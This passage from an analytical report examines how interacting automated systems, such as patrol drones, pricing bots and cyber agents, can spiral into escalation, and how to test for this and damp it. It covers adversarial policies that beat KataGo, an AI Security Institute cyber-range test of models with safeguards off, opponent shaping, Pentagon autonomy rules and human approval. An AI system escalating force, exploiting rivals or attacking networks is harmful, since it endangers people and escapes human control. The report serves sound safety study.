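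The main reply to the sceptics is that a side that waits for a person to respond may lose a fight against a faster, automated opponent before it has approved its first shot. Governments then face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to delegate such decisions to machines. It is like the one between the two patrol drones, but it arises earlier, when governments decide what to build.

Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would often be too slow. In January 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI support for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Keating reports that by early October Hegseth had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. These decisions show that the United States wants to move faster, but not that it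 intends to let software decide when to start shooting.

Speed can also reduce human approval to a formality. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with help from Maven, an AI command system. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once and may have approved some earlier. Keating also cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If people approve nearly everything the software recommends, the exchange will proceed much as if the software were deciding.

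The two arguments partly concern different decisions. The sceptics are persuasive about the choice to start a war, while the argument from speed applies best to what a weapon does once a fight has begun, or once its sensors indicate that one has. A state could therefore refuse to let a machine declare war and still let a patrol drone respond to a radar lock with a warning burst. That is a small response, but four small responses were enough to destroy one of the two imaginary drones.

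The pressure to delegate also depends on how much harm a minute's delay could do, which is far greater when a missile is approaching than when a ship is two days from port. In Ukraine, the main reason to remove the pilot was that jamming kept cutting the link, so even a state that valued human control could lose it for lack of a reliable signal. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a government letting uncrewed patrols fire on another state's forces in peacetime. The known cases of delegation come from wars already under way or from defences against incoming missiles.

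## Testing for escalation before systems are fielded

Whether two automated systems escalate depends on how each reacts to the other, but developers mostly test one system at a time. Hammond and colleagues make this criticism of today's AI systems in general. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the security of interacting agents as "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system, and that no one can predict this by studying each agent alone.

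### Why a fixed opponent proves little

If the two Amazon booksellers had first tested their pricing programs against a rival that always charged $100, one program would have listed the book at $127.06 and the other at $99.83. Both prices would have stayed there, and both programs would have passed. The test would have missed the escalation because a fixed rival never raises its price in response, so neither program would have raised its own price again.

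Some advanced tests also don't show how an attack might grow if an automated defence responded. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, so the test measured only how capable the models were as attackers.

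An opponent that reacts by a fixed rule is better, but it still doesn't learn. A rival that learns may find that a drone always turns away from a radar lock, and start locking on at every meeting. Its responses may also become stronger over time, like those of the two drones that updated after each patrol, so a pair that passes a test at the start may fail it two updates later. If either system will learn in the field, testers need to let both sides update over a long series of simulated patrols and repeat the measurements throughout.

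### Measuring the loop gain

A simple test can estimate the loop gain of a pair. The figures here are invented for illustration.

1. Run a simulated encounter and record how forcefully the system acts.
2. Run it again with the same start and the same random events, but raise the rival's level by one unit and keep it there.
3. Subtract the first result from the second. If the system acts 0.9 units more forcefully, its reply is 0.9.
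4. Do the same to a model of the rival. Suppose its reply is 1.3.
5. Multiply the two replies. The loop gain is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17.

The two systems escalate even though the first looks restrained because it always gives back less than it receives. A provocation of one unit grows to 4.8 units after ten rounds and 23 after twenty. Comparing two runs that differ only in the rival's move also separates a system's reaction from what it would have done anyway, which was difficult to do in the language models' wargames.

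The designer can also calculate the limits within which a system is safe. A system with a reply of 0.9 is safe only against rivals whose reply is below about 1.11. To be safe against a rival with a reply of 1.3, its reply must be below about 0.77. These limits are more useful than a pass or fail result because the designer is least sure of the rival's reply.

A tester can get the measurement wrong in several ways, one of which is stopping too soon. If the system replies with 0.4 units on the first turn, another 0.3 on the second and 0.2 on the third, a test that ends after one turn gives a loop gain of 0.52. The full reply is 0.9, and the pair still escalates, only more slowly.

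A system's response may also change with the level of the conflict. A drone might respond mildly to being shadowed but much more strongly to a radar lock, so testers should repeat the measurement at every level of escalation.

Horizontal escalation is also easy to miss. Suppose each side answers one unit of pressure at sea with 0.6 units at sea and 0.6 in cyberspace, and answers pressure in cyberspace the same way. A tester who recorded only events at sea would find a loop gain of 0.36. Across both domains, each side returns 1.2 units for every unit it receives, so the true loop gain is 1.44.

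### Playing against a varied population

The loop gain describes one pair, and a system may behave very differently with another partner, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents did. Testers can look for this kind of dependence as follows:

1. Collect opponents that differ in kind, such as earlier versions of the system, agents trained separately with other rewards, simple hand-written rules and human players.
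2. Keep some of these opponents out of training, so that the system meets them for the first time in the test.
3. Start the encounters from different incidents, including faults and deliberate provocations.
4. Record the highest level each encounter reaches and whether both sides return to routine.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a public set of tests on this principle in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The tests place trained agents among unfamiliar agents in more than 80 scenarios.

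An average result can hide a dangerous pairing. If a drone ends up shooting at one opponent out of fifty, its average looks excellent. But a rival state may fly only one kind of drone, and if that drone resembles the one opponent, every meeting will be dangerous. Testers should therefore examine the worst pairings individually. Testing against many opponents also gives little assurance by itself, since fifty agents trained in nearly the same way may behave much alike.

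### Training an opponent to break the system

A population contains only the opponents somebody thought to include. Testers can search for others by freezing the system and training a new agent, the adversary, solely to make it fail.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play, was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97 per cent of games. The adversary played ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It won by inducing KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

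In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat all three defended systems in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games, mostly with variations on the same trick. A developer who fixes a fault should therefore train a fresh adversary against the repaired system, because replaying the old attack tests only whether that attack still works.

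Go is zero-sum, so the adversary could be rewarded just for winning. Testers need to choose the reward more carefully when testing for escalation. If the adversary scores points for the highest level of escalation the encounter reaches, it will open fire unless the testers restrict it to milder acts, such as approaching too fast. With that restriction, it will look for the smallest provocation that leads to shooting. Finding that provocation matters even if no rival wants a fight, since a rival may commit it by accident.

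The testers should also train an adversary with the goals a rival state probably has, such as controlling more of the disputed water without losing aircraft. Testing against this adversary may expose the opposite fault, a system that avoids escalation by always giving way. A developer who tested only for escalation could field such a system and teach the rival that it can gain more by pressing.

### Tables of strategy against strategy

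The methods above test one version of a system at a time. To find out where two sides' successive upgrades might lead, testers can take several versions of each side's system, play each one against all of the other side's versions, and enter the average scores in a table. In this invented example, each of two drones can run software that stays calm, matches the rival's last move, or presses the rival. Drone A's score comes first in each pair.

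| | B calm | B matches | B presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A matches | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| A presses | 8, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose both sides begin with matching software and score 5 each, because they sometimes misread each other. A can raise its score to 6 by switching to calm software. B then does best to press, which gives it 8 and leaves A with 2. A's best response is to press as well, which raises its score to 4. Neither side can now gain by changing alone. Each upgrade helped the side that made it, but both end up with 4, less than they had at the start.

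Other tables have no such resting point, and the upgrades repeat in a cycle. The test by Biggar and Papadimitriou can find the stable cycles. Recording the highest level of escalation beside the scores in each box helps, because a pair may score well while coming close to a shooting.

The table's usefulness depends on which versions it includes. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to extend it by repeatedly training a new agent to do as well as possible against the current mix of strategies and adding that agent to the table. With twenty versions on each side and 200 runs for each pairing, a full table takes 80,000 simulated encounters, which is feasible with a fast simulator.

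If the possible actions are few and simple, analysts can calculate the best response without training anything. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention the program ARMOR, which Los Angeles International Airport used to plan its security. Models of this type produce a randomised plan, assuming that an attacker will respond to it as well as possible. They usually also assume that the attacker is perfectly rational, whereas real agents have limited time and computing power.

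### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets testing requirements for American weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Several of these requirements are relevant to escalation.

- Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
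- Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator.
- Later changes to a weapon require new tests, and its owner must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more.
- Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

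Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is in an exempt category. A modified version needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially.

These rules go well beyond testing a weapon alone, but they mainly cover an enemy that tries to defeat the weapon, for example by jamming it. They do not explicitly require anyone to measure how the weapon's own actions change what the enemy does next. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. In the story of the two drones, each drone aimed at exactly the target its rule specified. A test team could find no unintended engagements and still miss the escalation, unless the team looked for it under the heading of emergent behaviour.

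The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, and Velez-Green's "flash war" takes place in cyberspace. Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against other equipment don't need the senior approval if an operator supervises them. This exemption might cover a patrol drone that fires at another drone in self-defence. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approval for other weapons. The testing requirements still apply to weapons that are exempt from the senior approval or receive a waiver.

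The earlier directive required testing to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" (Scharre, 2023). The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no test can guarantee how an adapting enemy will behave, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

The directive may have changed again since then. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, though rival systems may adapt every few weeks. The memorandum also called for standard ways to test AI for national security and for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding.

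The same memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but testing takes time. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if it shortened testing. Congress may also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests, under a defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

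### What the tests can miss

The hardest problem is that the rival's system is secret. Testers have to model it from intelligence reports and past encounters, and any error in that model causes a proportional error in the estimated loop gain. If the rival's true reply is between 0.8 and 1.3, pairing it with a system whose reply is 0.9 gives a loop gain between 0.72 and 1.17. The rival may also update its software soon after the test. A good result therefore applies only to the range of rivals tested, and only for a limited time.

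Detecting rare faults takes many test runs. If a fault occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will not appear in 1,000 test runs, yet it would occur about five times a year in a fleet with 50,000 annual encounters. When a fault never appears in testing, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of runs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without the fault.

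Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by splitting the escalation into stages. Suppose one patrol in 1,000 leads to a radar lock, and one lock in 100 leads to a shot. Observing a hundred shots directly would take about ten million patrols. Measuring the two stages separately, with a hundred events in each, takes about 110,000 runs. But the second set of runs must start from radar locks like those that really occur, or the answer will be wrong.

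A simulator may also exaggerate the danger by leaving out things that calm real crises, such as a telephone call between commanders or a ship that visibly turns away, or understate it by leaving out sensor faults or a nervous crew nearby. Even if the simulator includes calming signals, the software may not recognise them, so testers should include encounters in which one side clearly backs down and measure whether the other side's level of escalation falls too.

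Trained adversaries can make a simulator's errors worse because they exploit any flaw that earns them points, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode on boxes. Before redesigning a drone because of an attack an adversary found, engineers could repeat the attack with real aircraft, without live weapons, to see whether it works outside the simulator.

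## Damping escalation inside the agents

If two systems escalate in a test, designers can change how their system learns or how strongly it responds. Some changes to the learning rule stop agents from cycling or spiralling, but the agents may then settle on a dangerous outcome. Limiting the strength of responses acts more directly on escalation, but a side that does this alone may fall behind its rival.

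### Looking one step ahead

In the xy game, where the two players pull the product xy in opposite directions, plain gradient steps of 0.1 carry them about 0.5 per cent further from equilibrium each time, because each responds to a position that the other is already leaving. The extragradient method corrects this with a trial step. Both players first work out where a normal step would take them:

trial x = x − ηy

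trial y = y + ηx

They then go back and take the real step, using the slope at the trial position:

new x = x − η(trial y) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = y + η(trial x) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Squaring and adding the new values gives the new squared distance from equilibrium, (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²). With a step size η of 0.1, each step shrinks the distance by about 0.5 per cent.

| Steps | Distance with plain steps | Distance with look-ahead |
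|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 139 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.007 |

This method requires each player to know the other's trial step, which a military rival is unlikely to share. The optimistic method needs only the rival's last two positions. It assumes the rival will repeat its latest change, so it replaces y with y + (y − previous y). De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, proved that it converges in the xy game if the step size is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. For steps of 0.1, their formula gives the same shrinkage of about 0.5 per cent.

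One player can damp much of the escalation alone. If only one player uses the optimistic method, the spiral almost stops growing, and the distance from equilibrium takes about 14,000 steps to double. If that player allows for twice the rival's latest change, the distance shrinks by 0.5 per cent a step, even though the rival takes plain steps.

A slow learning rate on one side can also offset a fast one on the other. In *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, Hadiji and Sachs (2026) found that the stability of an optimistic version of multiplicative weights depends on the product of the two sides' learning rates. In zero-sum games with scores between −1 and 1 and finitely many resting points, the players reach equilibrium if this product is at most one sixth. If one side learns at a rate of 1, the other can therefore keep the pair stable by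 learning at a rate of one sixth or less. But when Hadiji and Sachs made the rates very unequal in a simulated game, fewer starting points led to equilibrium within 10,000 steps.

Convergence may be extremely slow when the equilibrium gives some action a very low probability. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proved that in two-player zero-sum games the time needed to converge can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of any action at equilibrium. When the players' probabilities are close to 0 or 1, they barely respond to the players' scores, so the correction has little effect. This is a problem for weapons, because a good equilibrium would presumably make the most dangerous actions very rare.

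### Adding random exploration

Random exploration can also make learning settle. In a smooth form of Q-learning, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the exploration rate. The agent nearly always takes the action that looks best when T is small, but as T grows large it chooses almost evenly, so it responds less to changes in its rival's behaviour.

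*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that Q-learning settles at a single resting point in any game if every agent's exploration rate is above δ(N − 1). N is the number of agents, and δ is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another's score for a given action. The proof covers learning in continuous time, so agents that learn in large, separate steps could still fail to settle.

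In the prisoner's dilemma between the two patrol drones, δ is 2, so any exploration rate above 2 is enough. Without exploration, both drones would learn to always press. At a rate of about 2, each presses 62 per cent of the time and scores 2.38 instead of 2, because some of the random moves are restrained. But if one drone stops exploring and always presses, its score rises to 2.76 and the other's falls to 1.62.

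In 35 randomly generated games with five or seven players, Hussain and colleagues found that the players' total score generally fell as they all explored more. They also proved that, under certain conditions, agents that never settle earn at least as much in total, on average, as they would at equilibrium.

For armed systems, the larger problem is that agents may explore by shooting. If shooting scores 5 points less than the best action, an agent with an exploration rate of 2 would still shoot about 8 per cent as often as it took the best action. Designers could confine exploration to a simulator, but switching it off in the field would change the strategy the agents had settled on.

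In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) find that the exploration needed depends on how many others each agent reacts to. If fifty agents all affect one another, the condition is T > 49δ. In a ring, where each agent affects only its two neighbours, the condition is T > 2δ. When every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive amount of exploration is enough.

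Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, tested this on random networks in which most agents had few links. Learning settled even with 200 agents and low exploration rates, although Sanders and colleagues had found instability with as few as five agents when every agent affected every other. Designers of a drone swarm could apply this by limiting how many other aircraft each drone responds to, but they have less control over how many of the rival's drones respond to theirs.

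Real rivalries are rarely exactly zero-sum. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras showed in *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) that in games close to zero-sum, learners may keep changing their strategies but end up near the equilibrium of the nearby zero-sum game. Their bound on the distance from that equilibrium halves when the exploration rate doubles, but it grows with the difference between the two games. It is therefore of little use for a conflict that could ruin both sides, which is far from zero-sum.

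### When slower learning is not enough

Lowering the learning rate can reduce overshooting, but a given reduction may not be enough in a large population. Suppose drivers all use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads, and each road's delay equals the number of drivers on it. An even split between the roads becomes unstable once the number of drivers times their learning rate exceeds 4. At a rate of 0.1, it is unstable with more than 40 drivers, because too many of them move to the emptier road at once. With 1,600 drivers, the rate would have to be below 0.0025 to keep the split stable.

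In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023) let such agents adjust their own learning rates. The agents learned more slowly when one road had clearly been better and faster when the two had been about equal. In large enough populations, their behaviour was still chaotic. The rates in this model never fall below a fixed positive minimum, so the result doesn't rule out stability when rates shrink towards zero. But agents whose rates shrink that far almost stop adapting, which is dangerous if the rival keeps learning. The result is also about crowds that share a resource, so it is more relevant to large swarms than to a pair of drones.

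### Settling on a bad outcome

A learning rule that always converges may still converge to an outcome in which both sides fight. Hadiji and Sachs confirm the well-known result that an equilibrium is stable at any learning rate if each player always plays one action and would do worse by switching. The outcome in which both drones press meets this condition, so optimistic learners that start near it will stay there. In the game of chicken, the equilibrium in which both players randomise is unstable at every learning rate, and learners tend instead towards an outcome in which one side always gives way.

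Looking ahead can even speed up a climb. In the earlier example, where each side wants a level of force equal to 1 plus 1.2 times its rival's, a plain gradient step of 0.1 multiplies the distance from the resting level by 1.02, while an extragradient step of the same size multiplies it by 1.0204. The trial step cancels the outward drift when players circle each other, but when both sides are climbing, the trial position is higher than the current one, so each side responds more strongly.

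Scores that leave out the damage make escalation worse. De Montbrun and Renault describe games without limits on the players' choices, in which optimistic learners either reach an equilibrium or send both players' scores to infinity. They call the second outcome very desirable, which is reasonable if the scores measure everything that matters. But if each designer rewards a system only for how much force it can use, a runaway escalation could look like success to both designers.

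### Penalties and caps

A designer can act on escalation directly by penalising high levels of force. In the same example, suppose one side's score also loses ½cx² for its own level x. Its equation becomes

dx/dt = 1.2y − (1 + c)x + 1

so the penalty adds c to its restraint. The loop gain is 1.44 without a penalty, and one side alone can bring it below one with any c above 0.44. If c is 1, that side settles at a level of 3.9 and its rival at 5.7.

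The penalty has to rise faster than the level of force. A flat penalty of c per unit of force subtracts c from the side's grievance but leaves the loop gain unchanged, so the levels can still run away if they start high enough. A test that starts with small incidents would not reveal this. A de-escalation prompt may act as a loose penalty for a language model, but its exact strength is unknown.

A cap on the reply is simpler because it does not depend on an estimate of the rival's behaviour. Suppose one side plays 1 plus its rival's last move, and the rival plays 1 plus 1.5 times the first side's last move. The loop gain is 1.5, so both sides' moves grow without limit. If the first side caps its move at 10, the loop breaks because it can no longer respond to further rises, and the rival stops at 1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16. One seller could have stopped the textbook's price from climbing in the same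 way, by setting a maximum.

The pair may still settle at a dangerous level. If one drone is allowed to go no further than jamming, and its rival always goes one step higher, the drone ends up jamming the rival aircraft while the rival's targeting radar is locked on to it. A cap must also cover every kind of response, because a system that can't escalate further at sea might respond in cyberspace.

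### What restraint costs one side

Suppose an agent and its rival each play 1 plus a multiple of the other's last move. If the rival's multiple is 1.5, their moves settle only if the agent's multiple is below 0.67.

| Own multiple | Own level | Rival's level | Rival's lead | Rival's level ÷ own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 2.75 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
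| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The rival stays ahead in every row. More restraint narrows the rival's absolute lead but increases the ratio between the two levels, so the disadvantage to the restrained side depends on whether the difference or the ratio decides a fight. In Fearon's model of arms races, the ratio does. If an attacker needs twice the defender's force to win, the restrained side must keep its multiple above 0.25 to be safe from attack and below 0.67 to keep the pair stable. If the rival needs a smaller advantage or reacts more strongly, there may be no multiple that satisfies both conditions.

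A rival that learns can also raise its own multiple. If the restrained side's multiple is 0.4, the pair stays stable only while the rival's is below 2.5. A rival that starts at 1.5 and adds 0.1 after each patrol reaches that limit in ten patrols. It has reason to do this if firmness keeps working, as it did against GPT-5.2 in the open-ended nuclear crises. A fixed, mild response rule is therefore easy to exploit once the rival recognises it.

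### Forgiving an accident

Reciprocity gives the rival a reason to hold back. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. However, a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. If two drones both play tit-for-tat and one presses by mistake, the other presses on the next patrol, the first presses on the one after, and they alternate indefinitely.

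Occasional forgiveness ends the cycle of retaliation. If each drone ignores a hostile move one time in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average. Forgiveness by only one drone also ends the exchange, but it takes longer, with an average of four retaliations if the other drone caused the accident and five if the forgiving drone did.

A rival can exploit a drone that forgives too often. With the scores from the drones' prisoner's dilemma, a rival that always presses against a drone that forgives with probability f averages 2 + 2f. It would average 3 by holding back, so pressing gives it a higher score only if f is above one half. When f is one third, the rival averages 2.67 by always pressing. The forgiving drone averages 1.67 against such a rival, while strict tit-for-tat would average 2.

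Forgiving hostile moves at random is safer than always forgiving a fixed number of them. A drone that retaliates only after two hostile moves in a row would also recover from single accidents, but a rival could make a hostile move on every second patrol without triggering retaliation, for an average payoff of 3.5. Random forgiveness also means the drone doesn't have to judge whether a hostile act was accidental, as the rival would have every reason to claim.

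These figures assume that the two sides expect to meet many more times and that the forgiving side survives the accident. Forgiveness is therefore most useful for less severe acts, such as a radar lock, which a drone can ignore once and still respond to if it happens again. It is no use after a shot that destroys the drone. Designers can also teach forgiveness by including accidents in training, which is how Calvano and colleagues explain their pricing agents' recovery from price cuts.

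### Learning with the rival's learning in mind

If an agent adapts to its rival, the rival can train it. In opponent shaping methods, an agent considers how its actions will change what the other agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only once for every five of those updates, so it could learn from the whole course of its rival's learning.

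| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. In chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve almost every time. A state could plausibly teach a rival's drones to turn away in the same way. Shaping can also help both sides, as in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but can play safe alone. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in cooperation. They tested only one small model in games with two actions, so larger models in a real crisis might behave differently.

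Mutual shaping can lead to cooperation without such a reward. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half were against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents didn't know which opponent they faced and had to work it out from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other, apparently in three stages:

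1. Varied opponents taught the agents to adapt within a game.
2. This made them open to extortion, in which one agent gets the other to cooperate while often defecting itself.
3. When two agents both tried extortion, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues trained learning agents only against each other, or told them who their opponent was, the agents ended up defecting. Training against varied opponents may therefore be a way to prevent conflict as well as test for it. However, the cooperating agents had all trained in the same kind of mixed population, and a rival state may train its system differently.

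Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the learning signal. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the method's formula, which for two agents has this form:

adjusted advantage = own advantage + β × (own past advantages) × (rival's advantage)

The constant β sets the strength of the adjustment, and older results count for less. Suppose β is 0.5, the agent's past advantages add up to 2, and an action gives the rival an advantage of 1. The action then earns a bonus of 1. If the past advantages added up to −2, the same action would lose 1. The agent therefore learns to help the rival after good results and to harm it after bad ones. An accident that hurts the agent would also count against the rival, so this formula alone does not make the agent forgiving.

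*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to a language model with seven billion parameters. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. This reciprocity protects an agent from the exploitation that a simply restrained one would suffer. But if the rival never stops defecting, the agent keeps defecting too, and the conflict continues at whatever level the two have reached.

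## Limits imposed from outside: pauses, human authorisation and agreements

When two agents keep retaliating, a limit that doesn't depend on what either has learned can still stop them. Stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, have the most experience with such limits. Rival armed forces have no authority above them that can halt both sides, so each must limit its own systems or agree on limits with the other.

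### How markets pause

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts automated activity once it crosses a set threshold. In American share markets, the broadest circuit breaker halts trading when the S&P 500 index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
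| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Regulators added price limits on individual shares after the flash crash of 2010, when a five-second pause in one market had little effect on the others. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes.

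The index fell by 7 per cent on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading stopped each time. It never fell by 13 per cent, although it ended one of those days down 12 per cent. A working group led by the exchanges later concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without them.

China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day of the year. Three days later it fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7 per cent within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Because the two thresholds were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do it immediately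 or risk waiting until the next day.

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a model to show that prices become more volatile as they near a threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They find some support for this in market data. The exchanges' working group saw little sign of the effect in March 2020. It probably depends on the circuit breaker's design, and a wide gap between thresholds seems to reduce it.

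### What carries over to weapons

An exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through it. No trader gains by continuing during the halt, and the exchange can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. But if one state pauses its patrol drones, the other state's drones can continue, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

Two states could still agree to program the same threshold into their drones. For example, both aircraft might withdraw for an hour after any warning burst. The magnet effect would then be a serious problem, because a drone that expected to withdraw would have one last chance to improve its position. GPT-5.2 made a jump of this kind shortly before a deadline in Payne's nuclear game. The threshold should therefore be well below the first irreversible step. If a radar lock triggers the withdrawal, a last-minute rush to lock on doesn't destroy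 anything.

A pause leaves both agents' response rules unchanged, as the reset of the Amazon textbook's price did, so escalation may start again unless people use the time to change one of the rules.

### Bounds on area, time, targets and speed

A state can impose many limits on its own weapons without its rival's agreement. Such limits are particularly useful in war because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, once jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, only the instructions people gave before launch still matter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable.

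A limit on area can prevent an encounter. If a state keeps its drones five kilometres back from the disputed border, a gust of wind can't push one into a patrol on the other side. But the state can then no longer watch the strip in between, and the rival may occupy it.

A time limit, such as permission to fire that expires after two hours, prevents a lost drone from fighting on after the crisis is over. It would not stop four responses that take a few seconds.

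A state can also limit its drones to uncrewed targets. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that a rival would react less strongly to losing uncrewed equipment, but the limit only works if the drone's sensors can detect whether anyone is aboard. People nearby can also still be killed if nobody checks what is next to the target. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 was supposed to destroy fuel tanks.

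A limit on how fast a drone may escalate slows both sides even if only one adopts it, because each round of escalation involves a move by both. In the story of the two drones, the first drone responded twice, by locking on and then by shooting. If it had to wait two minutes before each of these steps, the exchange would take four minutes instead of a few seconds, and a supervisor might step in. But each wait also gives the rival two minutes to act without a response. If the rival skips the warning burst and shoots to destroy, the waiting drone is lost.

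Freezing a model in the field stops it from learning during an encounter, so the system on patrol is the one that engineers tested. On its own, this delays runaway escalation only briefly if the rival keeps learning. Suppose each drone responds with 0.9 times the other's strength, and learning raises that factor by 0.1 after every patrol. The loop gain, which is the product of the two factors, starts at 0.81 and exceeds one after two updates, or after three if one side freezes its model. A state that freezes its software therefore still needs to watch how the rival's responses change, and to withdraw or retest its own system when they do.

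### Asking a person first

A state can let software handle the lower steps of the escalation ladder and require a person to approve the higher ones. The choice of step matters. Suppose a fleet has 50,000 encounters a year, of which 2,500 lead to jamming and 50 to a radar lock, and one lock in 100 leads to a shot.

| Step that needs approval | Requests per year |
|---|---|
| Jamming | 2,500 |
| Locking on | 50 |
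| Shooting | One every two years |

An operator who approves seven jamming requests a day will probably start to approve them by habit. If approval is needed only for a shot, the operator has almost no practice and must decide while the rival's radar is already locked on. Requiring approval at the middle step looks best in this example, because requests are rare enough to deserve attention and nothing irreversible has happened yet.

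The rule also has to cover a lost link between the drone and its operator. A drone that needs approval to fire then holds fire, but if a person can only veto its decisions, it is still allowed to shoot. States that expect jamming will be tempted to choose the veto rule.

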